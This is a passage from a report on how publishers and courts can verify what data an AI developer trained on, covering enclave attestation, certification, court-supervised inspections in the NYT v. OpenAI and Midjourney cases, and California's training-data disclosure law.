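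A developer that trained on the publisher's 10,000 articles could leave them off its manifest and still pass all these checks. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that developers rarely bind claims about data and code cryptographically to the models they describe, so the record often doesn't identify the model securely. They propose an automatic gate that checks this evidence before a company lets a model or dataset into its systems.

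The signatures in these formats identify who made a false statement and make it hard for the developer to deny having made it, but the consequences depend on contracts and law. A manifest sworn in litigation puts more pressure on the person who signs it.

### Certifying that all the data was licensed

An outside organisation can also review the developer's records and vouch for them. The nonprofit Fairly Trained announced such a certification in January 2024, according to Berg's *Nonprofit Launches Certification For Non-Infringing AI Models* (2024). It has since certified a large language model, according to Mealey's *Accrediting Group Certifies 1st Large Language Model Trained On ‘Clean’ Data*.

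Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a model's training data to fall into one of four categories:

- A party with the necessary rights provided it under contract, specifically for training.
- It is available under an open licence that suits the use.
- It is in the public domain worldwide.
- The developer fully owns it.

A certifier can apply these rules to the sources an applicant lists by reading the contracts, asking whether the seller held the rights and checking that an open licence covers the use. But to find a source the applicant left out, it would need evidence from the training run itself. An honest applicant can also be wrong about its rights. For example, a contract for a publisher's archive might look sound even though the publisher had no right to license the syndicated articles in it for training.

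Liu and Sharma's software produces a chain of signed records, one for each training step. These records are evidence only if the developer can't alter the signing program on its own machine. Protected hardware gives the verifier a better reason to believe that the developer can't.

### What an enclave signs

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a chip. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change what is inside. Early enclaves held a single program, while newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine and extend the protection to graphics chips. An attested training run works roughly as follows:

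1. The verifier approves a training program and records its hash.
2. The chip loads the program into the enclave and computes the hash of what it loaded.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a statement containing the program's hash and the public key, so that whoever holds the data can confirm that the right program is running.
4. The data holder encrypts the documents so that only the enclave can read them.
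5. The program decrypts the documents, hashes them, trains the model and hashes the result.
6. The chip signs an attestation that binds the hashes of the program, the settings, the dataset and the finished model. The manufacturer has certified the signing key, which is supposed to stay inside the protected hardware.
7. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

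The verifier learns that a specific program produced a specific model from a specific dataset, without seeing the dataset or the model. If the program can read training data only through the function that hashes it, the developer can't add the 10,000 articles without changing the dataset's hash.

The chip would sign a valid attestation even if the program downloaded extra text from the internet or carried the articles hidden in its own files, so somebody must read the program. In *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), a trusted organisation approves each program and specifies which claims it may support, and the verifier rejects attestations from any other program. As with other proofs of training, any earlier model that supplied the starting weights needs its own attestation.

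An enclave can attest to data cleaning as well as training. It could run a paraphrasing program at close to normal speed, whereas proving the paraphrases of the publisher's articles cryptographically might take weeks. The verifier could then trace the data from the raw files to the finished model, but would still not detect paraphrases bought from another company. A developer cannot get an attestation for a model it has already trained on ordinary hardware, so it would have to retrain the model.

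Large datasets create another opening for a dishonest developer. They don't fit in the enclave's memory, so they stay on an unprotected disk, and the developer could change a document after the program has hashed it but before training uses it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, hash each document at the moment the program reads it for training. Training reads documents in random order, so they need a combined hash that doesn't depend on the order. They get one by multiplying the individual hashes, modulo a large prime q:

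dataset hash = h(d₁) × h(d₂) × … × h(dₙ) mod q

If q is 101 and three documents have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by q, whatever order the hashes are multiplied in. Without the third document, the remainder would be 15. Each document's hash also covers its position in the dataset, so the verifier would notice if the developer supplied a different document from the one the program requested.

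### Searching the data without seeing it

The publisher still needs to know whether its articles are in the attested dataset. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and a program to run them. Neither side sees the other's material, and the enclave releases only one overall result.

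The system was used to test how a model behaves, but it could also search training data. The developer would supply the dataset, the publisher its articles and the auditor a search program. The enclave would sign the number of matches together with the hashes of the dataset, articles and program. The publisher could then check that the dataset's hash was the same as in the training attestation, which would show that the program had searched the data the model was trained on.

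The search program could use any matching rule the parties agreed on. It could count shared runs of words, or have a language model look for paraphrases, which would be much harder with private set intersection.

A dishonest auditor could write a program that hides pieces of the dataset in its answer. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the program, but the developer cannot see it. Limiting the size of the answer gives the developer further protection. A count between 0 and 10,000 carries less than 14 bits of information, which is less than two characters of ordinary text. The developer would also have to limit the number of searches.

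The search itself should take a manageable amount of computing time. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about 2.4 milliseconds to hash each piece of training text inside the enclave. At that rate, hashing a billion documents would take about 28 days on one processor core, or less than a day on 32 cores.

Enclaves can also check claims about the make-up of a dataset. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) set out the problem of proving to a customer or regulator that, for example, a required share of the records describes women. Some of the same researchers later built Laminator, partly because the earlier methods either inferred the share unreliably from the model's behaviour or used cryptography that required retraining the model for every verifier. In Laminator, the program in the enclave counts the records. For 24,000 census records, counting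 by sex took 4 milliseconds and producing the attestation took about 30.

The same program could count the documents labelled "licensed", but the count would be only as reliable as the labels. Duddu and colleagues leave claims about the data's origin to outside certifiers.

### Scale and overhead

Early systems ran on CPUs, which are far too slow for large models. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's enclaves at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU without an enclave. Each token cost 48 times as much in the enclave. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a CPU that had no enclave, so the enclave roughly doubled the cost and the use of a CPU accounted for the rest.

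Graphics chips with built-in protection have removed most of that slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

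| System | What it trained | Hardware | Extra time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Small classifiers, up to 14.7 million parameters | Intel processor | At most 0.32% | The same work without hashing and signing |
| Spoczynski and colleagues | BERT, an older language model, further training | Intel processor | Under 8%, in preliminary tests | Not stated |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 | 6% | The same enclave without hashing and signing |
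| Asad and Grunseid | Models with 41 and about 43 billion parameters | Eight Nvidia B200 chips | 11% to 13%, or 24% in a faster number format | The same machine without protection |

The first and third rows leave out the overhead of the enclave, and the last row leaves out the overhead of attestation. A developer would incur both. Hashing should add relatively little for large models, because a larger model takes longer to train on a document but the time to hash that document stays the same. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that hashing added about 2% or less overhead to the further training of models with up to 8 billion parameters.

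Hashing adds proportionally more time when the program does little else with each document. When a large collection of books stayed on disk, hashing increased the time needed to compute statistics on it from 332 minutes to 577, or by 74%. The researchers report an overhead of 42.5% because they divide the extra time by the new total. The increase was negligible when the whole collection fitted in the enclave's memory.

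Nobody appears to have measured attested training at the scale of a leading commercial model, which takes thousands of chips in many machines. In Asad and Grunseid's experiments, the extra time came entirely from encrypting traffic between the eight chips. The problem is worse between machines, because the protection blocks the fast direct route from one machine's graphics chips to another's, so the data has to pass through the ordinary processors. Asad and Grunseid expect newer hardware to remove this detour but did not measure how much time it adds. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave attestation across many machines to future work, including what to do if one machine is compromised.

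If the 13% did carry over to a run with $500 million of computing, protection would cost another $65 million. A developer with older graphics chips could use the design in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which certifies a privacy-protecting form of training. There, an enclave on the ordinary processor holds the model, sends the heavy calculations to the unprotected graphics chips and recomputes a random sample of their results. As with re-running training, a sample could easily miss cheating confined to a few steps.

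### When the developer owns the machine

Cloud customers use enclaves to protect their data from whoever runs the machine. In the publisher's dispute, the developer may run the machine, which would give the party whose claim the verifier is checking physical access to the hardware.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, published in 2025, in which researchers placed a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, and both attacks exploited this to extract secrets. A full fix requires new hardware. Schnabl and colleagues had relied on memory encryption to keep out physical attackers, while Atlas and PAL*M, Laminator's successor, exclude physical attacks from their guarantees.

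The stolen secrets can include the keys used to sign attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that one of the physical attacks obtained such a key from Intel's system. The paper's own attack used only software to extract the root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. A developer with a stolen key could sign an attestation for a training run that never happened. The paper reports that AMD has introduced partial defences against some of the weaknesses in memory protection.

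If the developer runs the machine, its data stays secret, but it may be able to forge the result by breaking into the enclave. If the publisher's expert runs it, the main risk is that the developer's data could be exposed. A third party's guarded data centre is safer for both, and *TEE Anchor* notes that such places are better protected against physical attacks. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already offer protected graphics chips, though the verifier would still have to check whether the cloud company has a stake in the developer.

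To search the training data, the parties could run the same program on hardware from several manufacturers. A dishonest developer would then have to break every system to forge matching results. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that breaking a single system would be enough to leak the data.

An attestation can also lose its value as evidence later. Suppose a developer attests to a training run in 2026 and researchers break that type of chip in 2028. The manufacturer can tell verifiers to stop trusting the chip, but a court would still have to decide how much weight to give the old attestation. An entry in a public log would show that the attestation existed before the attack became public, but it couldn't rule out that the developer had discovered the attack earlier.

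### Enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs?

Enclaves are far faster than zero-knowledge proofs. Enclave protection made training 11% to 24% slower on one machine, whereas the largest zero-knowledge proofs of training took about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. If those ratios held at the scale of the $500 million run, enclaves would add at most $120 million to its cost, and proofs would add about $500 billion.

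A verifier has to trust more people with an enclave than with a zero-knowledge proof, which relies only on the mathematics and on whoever translated the training procedure into the proof system. An enclave is secure only if the verifier can trust the makers of both the processor and the graphics chip, everyone with physical access to the servers, and whoever reviewed the program. A regulator might accept that for routine checks but hesitate when a developer facing billions in damages runs its own hardware.

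The parties could combine the two methods. An enclave could attest to the training, which takes too much computation to prove cryptographically, and produce a commitment to the dataset. The developer could then use a zero-knowledge proof for the much smaller claim that the committed dataset contains none of the publisher's articles. Duddu and colleagues designed Laminator so that verifiers can add such proofs to its attestations. But if the enclave had been compromised, the zero-knowledge proof might apply to a dataset that the developer never used.

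Neither method can verify that a document's licence is genuine. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted hardware can confirm which website the report came from, but not whether the report is correct. Similarly, an enclave could confirm that a licence record came from a rights agency's server, but the agency could still be wrong about who owns the article.

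## Court-ordered inspection under protective orders

A developer can decline to publish a commitment or to train in an enclave. But if a publisher sues in the United States, a judge can order the developer to open its training data to the publisher's lawyers and experts. They can then search the documents instead of testing the model.

Testing the models would have settled little in the lawsuit that the New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Experts for several of the newspapers sent OpenAI's models more than 250 million prompts and got them to reproduce parts of less than 2.6% of the articles in dispute, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). At that rate, the publisher in the invented case would get such evidence for fewer than 260 of its 10,000 articles.

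### Who may see the data

In discovery, the publisher can ask to inspect the training data, send written questions that the developer must answer under oath, and question a witness whom the developer chooses to speak for it. The evidence must be relevant to the case and in proportion to what is at stake. If the developer refuses, the publisher can ask the judge to order it to comply.

Trade secrets are not exempt. Instead, the judge issues a protective order, which limits who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it. The two sides usually negotiate the terms, and the judge signs them. In the newspapers' case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) lists who may see material marked "attorneys' eyes only":

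- The other side's outside lawyers and their staff.
- Up to five of its in-house lawyers, if they take no part in competitive or editorial decisions.
- Its experts.
- The court, and suppliers such as court reporters.
- Anyone who wrote or received the document in the first place.

The in-house lawyers and experts must first sign an undertaking to obey the order. Microsoft also agreed to let four named people at the Times, including the publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, see its material, except for anything about licensing deals.

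Agreements with third parties have a stricter level of protection, and only outside lawyers may read them. This restriction makes a claim such as "we licensed everything" harder to check. The publisher's in-house lawyers may know best whether a syndication deal covered the disputed articles, but they could not read the developer's contract with the syndication partner unless both parties to the contract gave permission.

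Under a protective order, the developer has to trust the few people who read the data not to disclose it, and the court can punish them if they do. A zero-knowledge proof would not reveal the data to anyone.

### A laptop in a locked room

Microsoft and the newspapers agreed on rules for one inspection in March 2025, which the judge approved as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). An inspection works as follows:

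1. The newspapers give five days' notice and name the people who will come. Each visitor shows photo identification and signs a log.
2. Microsoft provides the data on a secured laptop in a locked room, in the form in which it normally keeps it. Visitors may not bring in phones, cameras or drives.
3. The experts search the data with the tools on the laptop. They can ask for other software or files a week ahead, and Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse. With notice, a search can run around the clock for several days.
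4. The experts take notes on a separate computer. They may record the number of matches, file sizes and match scores, but may not copy any training data into their notes.
5. If they need some of the text for a court filing, they save a limited portion in a folder called "Print Request", with its file name and line numbers. Microsoft has seven business days to hand it over or object. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.

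Microsoft may watch from outside the room, but only to make sure that nobody records or copies the data.

This arrangement suits an inclusion claim. The publisher's experts could load the 10,000 articles onto the laptop and search for shared runs of words. They could leave with a count of the matches and later obtain printouts of the best ones. The main drawback for the publisher is that the developer would see which files and programs the experts wanted to use.

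The inspection protocol is much less useful for verifying a claim that data was excluded from training. It defines training data as data used to post-train OpenAI's models, because Microsoft said it had taken no part in the other stages. The newspapers reserved the right to challenge that. If their articles had been used only in pre-training, even a perfect search of the laptop would not have found them. Microsoft also does not promise in the protocol that the data is complete. It can add data it finds later, and the newspapers can request data they learn about elsewhere.

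### A full copy and a sworn declaration

The film studios suing Midjourney, which makes an image generator, obtained much more. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge in California approved terms that both sides had negotiated, filed as Docket 212. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) summarises what Midjourney must do:

- Identify every place where it stores the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model.
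- Confirm in writing that those places hold all of the data.
- Copy everything into cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control and Midjourney cannot reach.
- Supply a manifest, and a declaration under penalty of perjury that it has excluded nothing. A named person must sign the declaration, and the studios can question that person under oath.

The copy includes captions, other descriptive data and any embedding vectors that Midjourney has kept. An embedding vector is a list of numbers that describes what an image shows, and similar images have similar vectors. The studios' experts could use the vectors to look for pictures resembling a particular character, even if the files had uninformative names.

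The studios can run any search without asking Midjourney to install software, and Midjourney cannot see their searches. However, Midjourney gives up physical control of the data. The court can punish anyone who leaks the copy, but the data would no longer be secret.

The declaration addresses completeness, which the Microsoft protocol left open. A cryptographic commitment alone does not show that the developer trained on the committed data and nothing else, whereas in the declaration someone swears that these are all the data used for these models. A false answer is risky but still possible, and the signer may be honestly wrong, for example about a collection that a former colleague used and never recorded.

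The risk depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who finds that a party destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from the other side may presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or tell the jury to do so. For a developer that hid the 10,000 articles, that could be worse than admitting to them. The chance of getting caught depends on what the studios can compare with the manifest, such as emails, training code, download records and the testimony of former employees. Detecting an omitted dataset therefore depends on documents and witnesses, rather than on mathematics as with a forged hash.

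Even a full copy of the training data may not explain how the developer chose it. Artists suing Midjourney received its training data on hard drives and through Google Cloud, according to the *Andersen v. Stability AI Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), but the two sides were still arguing about Midjourney's filters. Midjourney had said that it filtered two public collections, LAION-400M and LAION-5B, to prepare "a dataset of desirable images". In a joint letter to the judge, *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (2025), the artists asked for each filter's name, purpose and cut-off, and for a list of the datasets and models it applied to. They were particularly interested in a filter for watermarks, which artists put on pictures to show ownership, because it might show that Midjourney had recognised copyrighted works.

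Midjourney answered that the artists had misunderstood the watermark filter. It also argued that they had asked how it trained its models without mentioning filters, and it offered to answer a new question. A verifier in discovery therefore needs to know enough about training to ask precise questions, because the other side has no duty to volunteer information that the verifier did not request.

### What the newspapers' inspection found and lost

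The newspapers inspected OpenAI's data separately. Much of what is public about this inspection comes from their motion for sanctions, in which they accuse OpenAI of obstruction (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In September 2024, OpenAI told the judge it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. It offered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set of computers in a single room in San Francisco. The newspapers' lawyers and experts flew there to run the searches themselves. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress.

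In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines. By then, the newspapers' teams had spent more than 150 hours searching, according to the news report *OpenAI erases evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI recovered some of the data, but it was too incomplete and unreliable to show where the articles had been used. OpenAI's lawyers called the erasure a glitch, and the newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to believe it was intentional. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

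The results were vulnerable because they were stored on a machine the developer controlled. Under the Microsoft protocol, experts take their notes away at the end of each day, so in such an accident they would lose the matching text but keep their match counts. Under the Midjourney order, the studios' side holds both the data and the results.

In a motion of September 2026, the newspapers eventually put the number of articles taken at 10.8 million, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI still writes of its "alleged use" of particular works, but it acknowledges in its own motion that it trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on other web collections, and that these included news articles. Its main defence is fair use. The dispute is therefore now largely about whether OpenAI was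 allowed to use news articles, rather than whether it used them.

The newspapers now allege that the sandbox was unnecessary because OpenAI already had tools, from a project called Giraffe, to search its training data for their articles. Their account also shows how long discovery can take to expose a gap in what a party has disclosed. They say the word "Giraffe" first appeared in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. In February 2025 they identified related datasets from an internal document and a directory of code. They obtained detailed testimony only in April 2026, after fact discovery had closed, when the judge made OpenAI's witness return for a second round of questions.

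OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in the Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal reply, OpenAI said the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Whoever is right, the judge had to rely on OpenAI's description of its own tools to decide how the inspection would work.

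### Deleted books and a list of works

Inspection cannot help if the data no longer exists. OpenAI deleted two collections of pirated books before a group of authors sued it. It first told the authors it had deleted the books because it wasn't using them, but later argued that its reasons were confidential communications with its lawyers. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion, Law360 reported. OpenAI asked the district judge to overturn the order. At a hearing in January 2026, the district judge said the messages might be privileged, but that OpenAI's change of position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

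OpenAI's reasons for deleting the books matter because a company that knowingly infringes copyright faces higher damages. US law allows up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful, compared with $30,000 otherwise. The reasons also affect what the court may do about the missing evidence, since it can presume the data was unfavourable to OpenAI only if OpenAI meant to keep it from the authors. Even if the authors learned the reasons, they would still need a surviving file list, a record of the downloads, or evidence from the models to identify the books.

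Anthropic's records were good enough to produce such a list. The company settled the authors' claims in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in 2025 for $1.5 billion. The two sides started with the catalogues of the two pirate libraries that Anthropic had downloaded, which held more than seven million files. They removed duplicates and kept only books with a standard identification number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. This left about 480,000 works, so the settlement came to roughly $3,100 per work.

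The list determines who gets paid, but it records downloads, so it can include books that Anthropic never trained on and can omit books that Anthropic bought, scanned and trained on. It also omits pirated books without a timely registration. News articles would be harder to list this way because they have no equivalent of a book's identification number and often exist in several versions.

### Why 385 records?

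The studios suing Midjourney also want to know how often its users generate pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, but the database of requests and images is too large for anyone to read. *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026), an analysis by Minerva26, a company that tracks discovery rulings, explains two earlier orders in the case. For each character or group of characters, Midjourney searches its records for agreed keywords and hands over a random sample of 385 matching requests with their results.

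The number comes from the standard formula for estimating a share from a random sample:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here e is the acceptable error, p is the true share, and z is 1.96 for a confidence level of 95%. Nobody knows p in advance, so the formula uses 0.5, which requires the largest sample. For an error of five percentage points:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.16

Rounding up gives 385. If 70% of the sampled pictures show Darth Vader, the true share is probably between 65% and 75%. This five-point margin hardly depends on the size of the database, but it represents far more pictures in a larger one. Minerva26 points out that five points is 2,500 pictures in a group of 50,000 and 2.5 million in a group of 50 million.

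The studios can check the sample instead of trusting Midjourney to pick it fairly. Midjourney computes a SHA-256 hash of each matching record's identification number, sorts the hashes and takes the 385 lowest. The draw is effectively random because the numbers already exist and nobody can predict a hash without computing it. Midjourney gives the studios a list of every matching record's number and hash, without the contents. The studios can sort the list themselves to check the draw, and if a record they know about is missing, they can show that the search failed to find it. A responsible employee must certify that Midjourney followed the method.

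This check has the same limit as a dataset manifest. The studios can spot a missing record only if they know it existed, so they could not detect a private request deleted before Midjourney made the list.

A sample of 385 is also too small to detect rare items reliably. If none of the sampled pictures shows the character, the true share could still be almost 0.8%, or about 390,000 pictures in a group of 50 million. A sample that small would almost certainly miss the publisher's articles, which are even rarer.

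### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

The newspapers wanted records of what ChatGPT had told its users, to see how often it repeated their articles. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these conversations, mostly compressed, and says it must decompress them before searching them. In its objection to the order that followed, OpenAI (2025) says the newspapers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked the court for 120 million and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

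OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million conversations for the newspapers' content and hand over only the matches. The newspapers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI argued that handing over the rest would expose the private lives of millions of people for no purpose. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. As Minerva26 explains, conversations that don't contain the articles are still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. The judges found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order gave users enough privacy.

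The first version OpenAI produced had more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and the magistrate judge called it "unusable". A more readable version arrived a week before fact discovery ended.

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the newspapers' articles in the sample of 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. The newspapers' experts got rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, according to OpenAI. If the sample is representative, the OpenAI expert's rate would mean about 12,000 cases in every ten billion conversations, or between about 8,000 and 18,000 allowing for sampling error. The newspapers dispute that it is representative. They say OpenAI had deleted more than a million of the conversations they selected and lost another 731,402 to a processing error, and that it replaced them with others.

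In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from repeating protected books and articles. They appear to be two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had compiled for its own tests.

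The older logs are therefore better evidence of what the models had memorised. But neither set provides much evidence of what was in the training data, because few people ask a chatbot to recite old news. The logs mainly help the court judge whether ChatGPT harms the newspapers' business by replacing their articles.

### Would a judge admit a statistical test?

A publisher that can search the training data has little need for membership inference. One that cannot, because the developer has deleted the data, might have to ask an expert to testify about a statistical test. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs such testimony. Since an amendment in 2023, it has stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions:

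- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The expert used reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court listed factors that a judge may consider in deciding whether a method is reliable: whether others can test it and have done so, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards exist for carrying it out, and whether specialists in the field generally accept it.

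A membership test on a single article would be open to challenge because outsiders cannot establish its error rate on a commercial model. The developer's expert could also cite the near-copy experiment, in which the test flagged almost every article that the model had never seen. Other researchers have reviewed and tested these methods extensively, but much of that work would help the developer.

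Testimony based on dataset inference would have a better chance of being admitted if the publisher had chosen its held-out articles at random before publication. If the publisher offered newer articles or drafts instead, a judge might accept the method in general but exclude the testimony because the expert had not applied it reliably to these articles. The standards for applying the method are also unsettled, since different ways of preparing the scores can give different results.

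A planted random string fits the rule best because the expert can state the maximum false positive rate, derive it in a few lines, and show the dated record of the candidates. Long verbatim passages are also easy to defend, although their error rate is an estimate.

Discovery could improve the weaker tests. OpenAI says the newspapers' experts worked with models the public cannot use. An expert with such access might obtain exact token probabilities, an earlier version of the model as a reference, and documents the developer had set aside for its own testing.

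No American court appears to have ruled on whether a membership inference test is admissible as proof of training. The leading cases have not depended on such a test. Anthropic's records showed which books it had copied, and OpenAI acknowledges training on collections that include news. The question is most likely to arise when a developer denies using a work and the training data no longer exists.

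### Cost, delay and secrecy

The newspapers say their dispute with OpenAI over searches and logs took at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery. That is much less than it would cost to repeat a large training run, but more than most authors or small publishers could afford outside a class action.

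The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that nearly three years later, in September 2026, the two sides were asking the judge to rule without a trial. The studios sued Midjourney in June 2025 and waited 15 months for the order on its training data. Developers replace their models several times in that time, so an inspection usually covers models that few people still use.

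Most of what the inspectors learn also stays secret. The public version of the newspapers' sanctions motion redacts much of the testimony about OpenAI's search tools. Another publisher that suspects the same developer cannot read the experts' full reports and may have to start over with its own lawsuit. If the case settles, the public may never learn what the data contained.

A publisher must also have some evidence before it sues, because a judge will dismiss a complaint that does not state enough facts to make the claim plausible. The judge may also postpone discovery until that question is settled. A judge dismissed the claim by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet that OpenAI had removed author and copyright information from its training material, and in June 2025 refused to reconsider, according to Law360. The Times fared better, and its inspection of OpenAI's data began months before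 the judge ruled on the motions to dismiss.

The weaker outside tests can help support a complaint even if a court might later exclude them under Rule 702, because a complaint needs plausible facts, not admissible expert testimony. A positive result from dataset inference and server logs showing that the developer's software had visited the publisher's site might be enough to get the case to discovery, where the publisher could search the training data directly for its articles.

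German civil procedure has no general discovery, so each side mostly has to prove its case with evidence it already holds. GEMA could do this in its suit against OpenAI over song lyrics because OpenAI agreed that it had trained on the lyrics and its chatbot repeated them on request. German copyright law lets a claimant demand to inspect a particular document or object, but only after showing that infringement is sufficiently likely.

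German courts can limit what such an inspection reveals. In a procedure that courts in Düsseldorf developed for patent cases, an independent expert examines the evidence, and the claimant's lawyers must keep the findings secret even from their own client until the court decides what to release. Such an expert could search a developer's data for the 10,000 articles and report only the number of matches. But the publisher would first have to persuade the court that the developer had probably used the articles, and for most of them the model's output would provide no evidence of that.

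## Disclosure laws and shifting the burden of proof

Legislators have looked for ways to help a publisher that suspects a developer of training on its articles but lacks the evidence to sue. Some laws make every developer describe its training data, either to the public or to a regulator. Some proposals would have courts assume that the developer used the publisher's articles unless the developer can prove otherwise.

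### Twelve topics and no list of works

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main provision, *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets online. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022, except those used only for security, for flying aircraft or by federal agencies for defence. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the 12 topics listed in the law in fewer than 300 words for all the company's systems together.

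| What the law asks | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points, in ranges if need be | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Some may be under copyright, some is in the public domain |
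| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Some comes through partnerships |
| Whether it includes personal information | Some may |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Some may |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Various techniques, to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected it | From about 2018 until now |
| When the developer first used it | 2021 |
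| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

The law does not require a list of individual works, and OpenAI does not name any datasets in its summary. If the developer in the invented case posted the same summary, every sentence could be true whether or not the developer had trained on the publisher's 10,000 articles, so the summary would not change the odds that it had.

Other developers have published similarly general disclosures. xAI posted what it called a high-level disclosure on 30 December 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the disclosure as naming broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

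A more specific summary might name a web archive and the dates of collection. A publisher could then check whether the archive held its articles at that time. The dates would also help an expert choose articles that the model cannot have seen, which the statistical tests need for comparison. But the developer writes the summary, and the law does not require an outside party to check it against the data.

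The law also sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis named California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. A false summary could therefore be costly, but only if someone discovered it was false.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, the day before it posted its disclosure. It asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused. He agreed that xAI faced a real risk of enforcement, because its disclosure was partial and the state would not promise to leave it alone, but found that it had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three arguments.

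xAI first argued that its datasets were trade secrets and that forcing it to publish them would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's account too abstract. The company had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and it had not said that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way.

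xAI also argued that the law was too vague, since it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is not exhaustive. The judge noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He added that a list can give fair warning without being complete.

The free speech argument came closest to succeeding. When a state makes a company publish something, it regulates the company's speech, and the outcome often depends on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three candidates:

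- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive.
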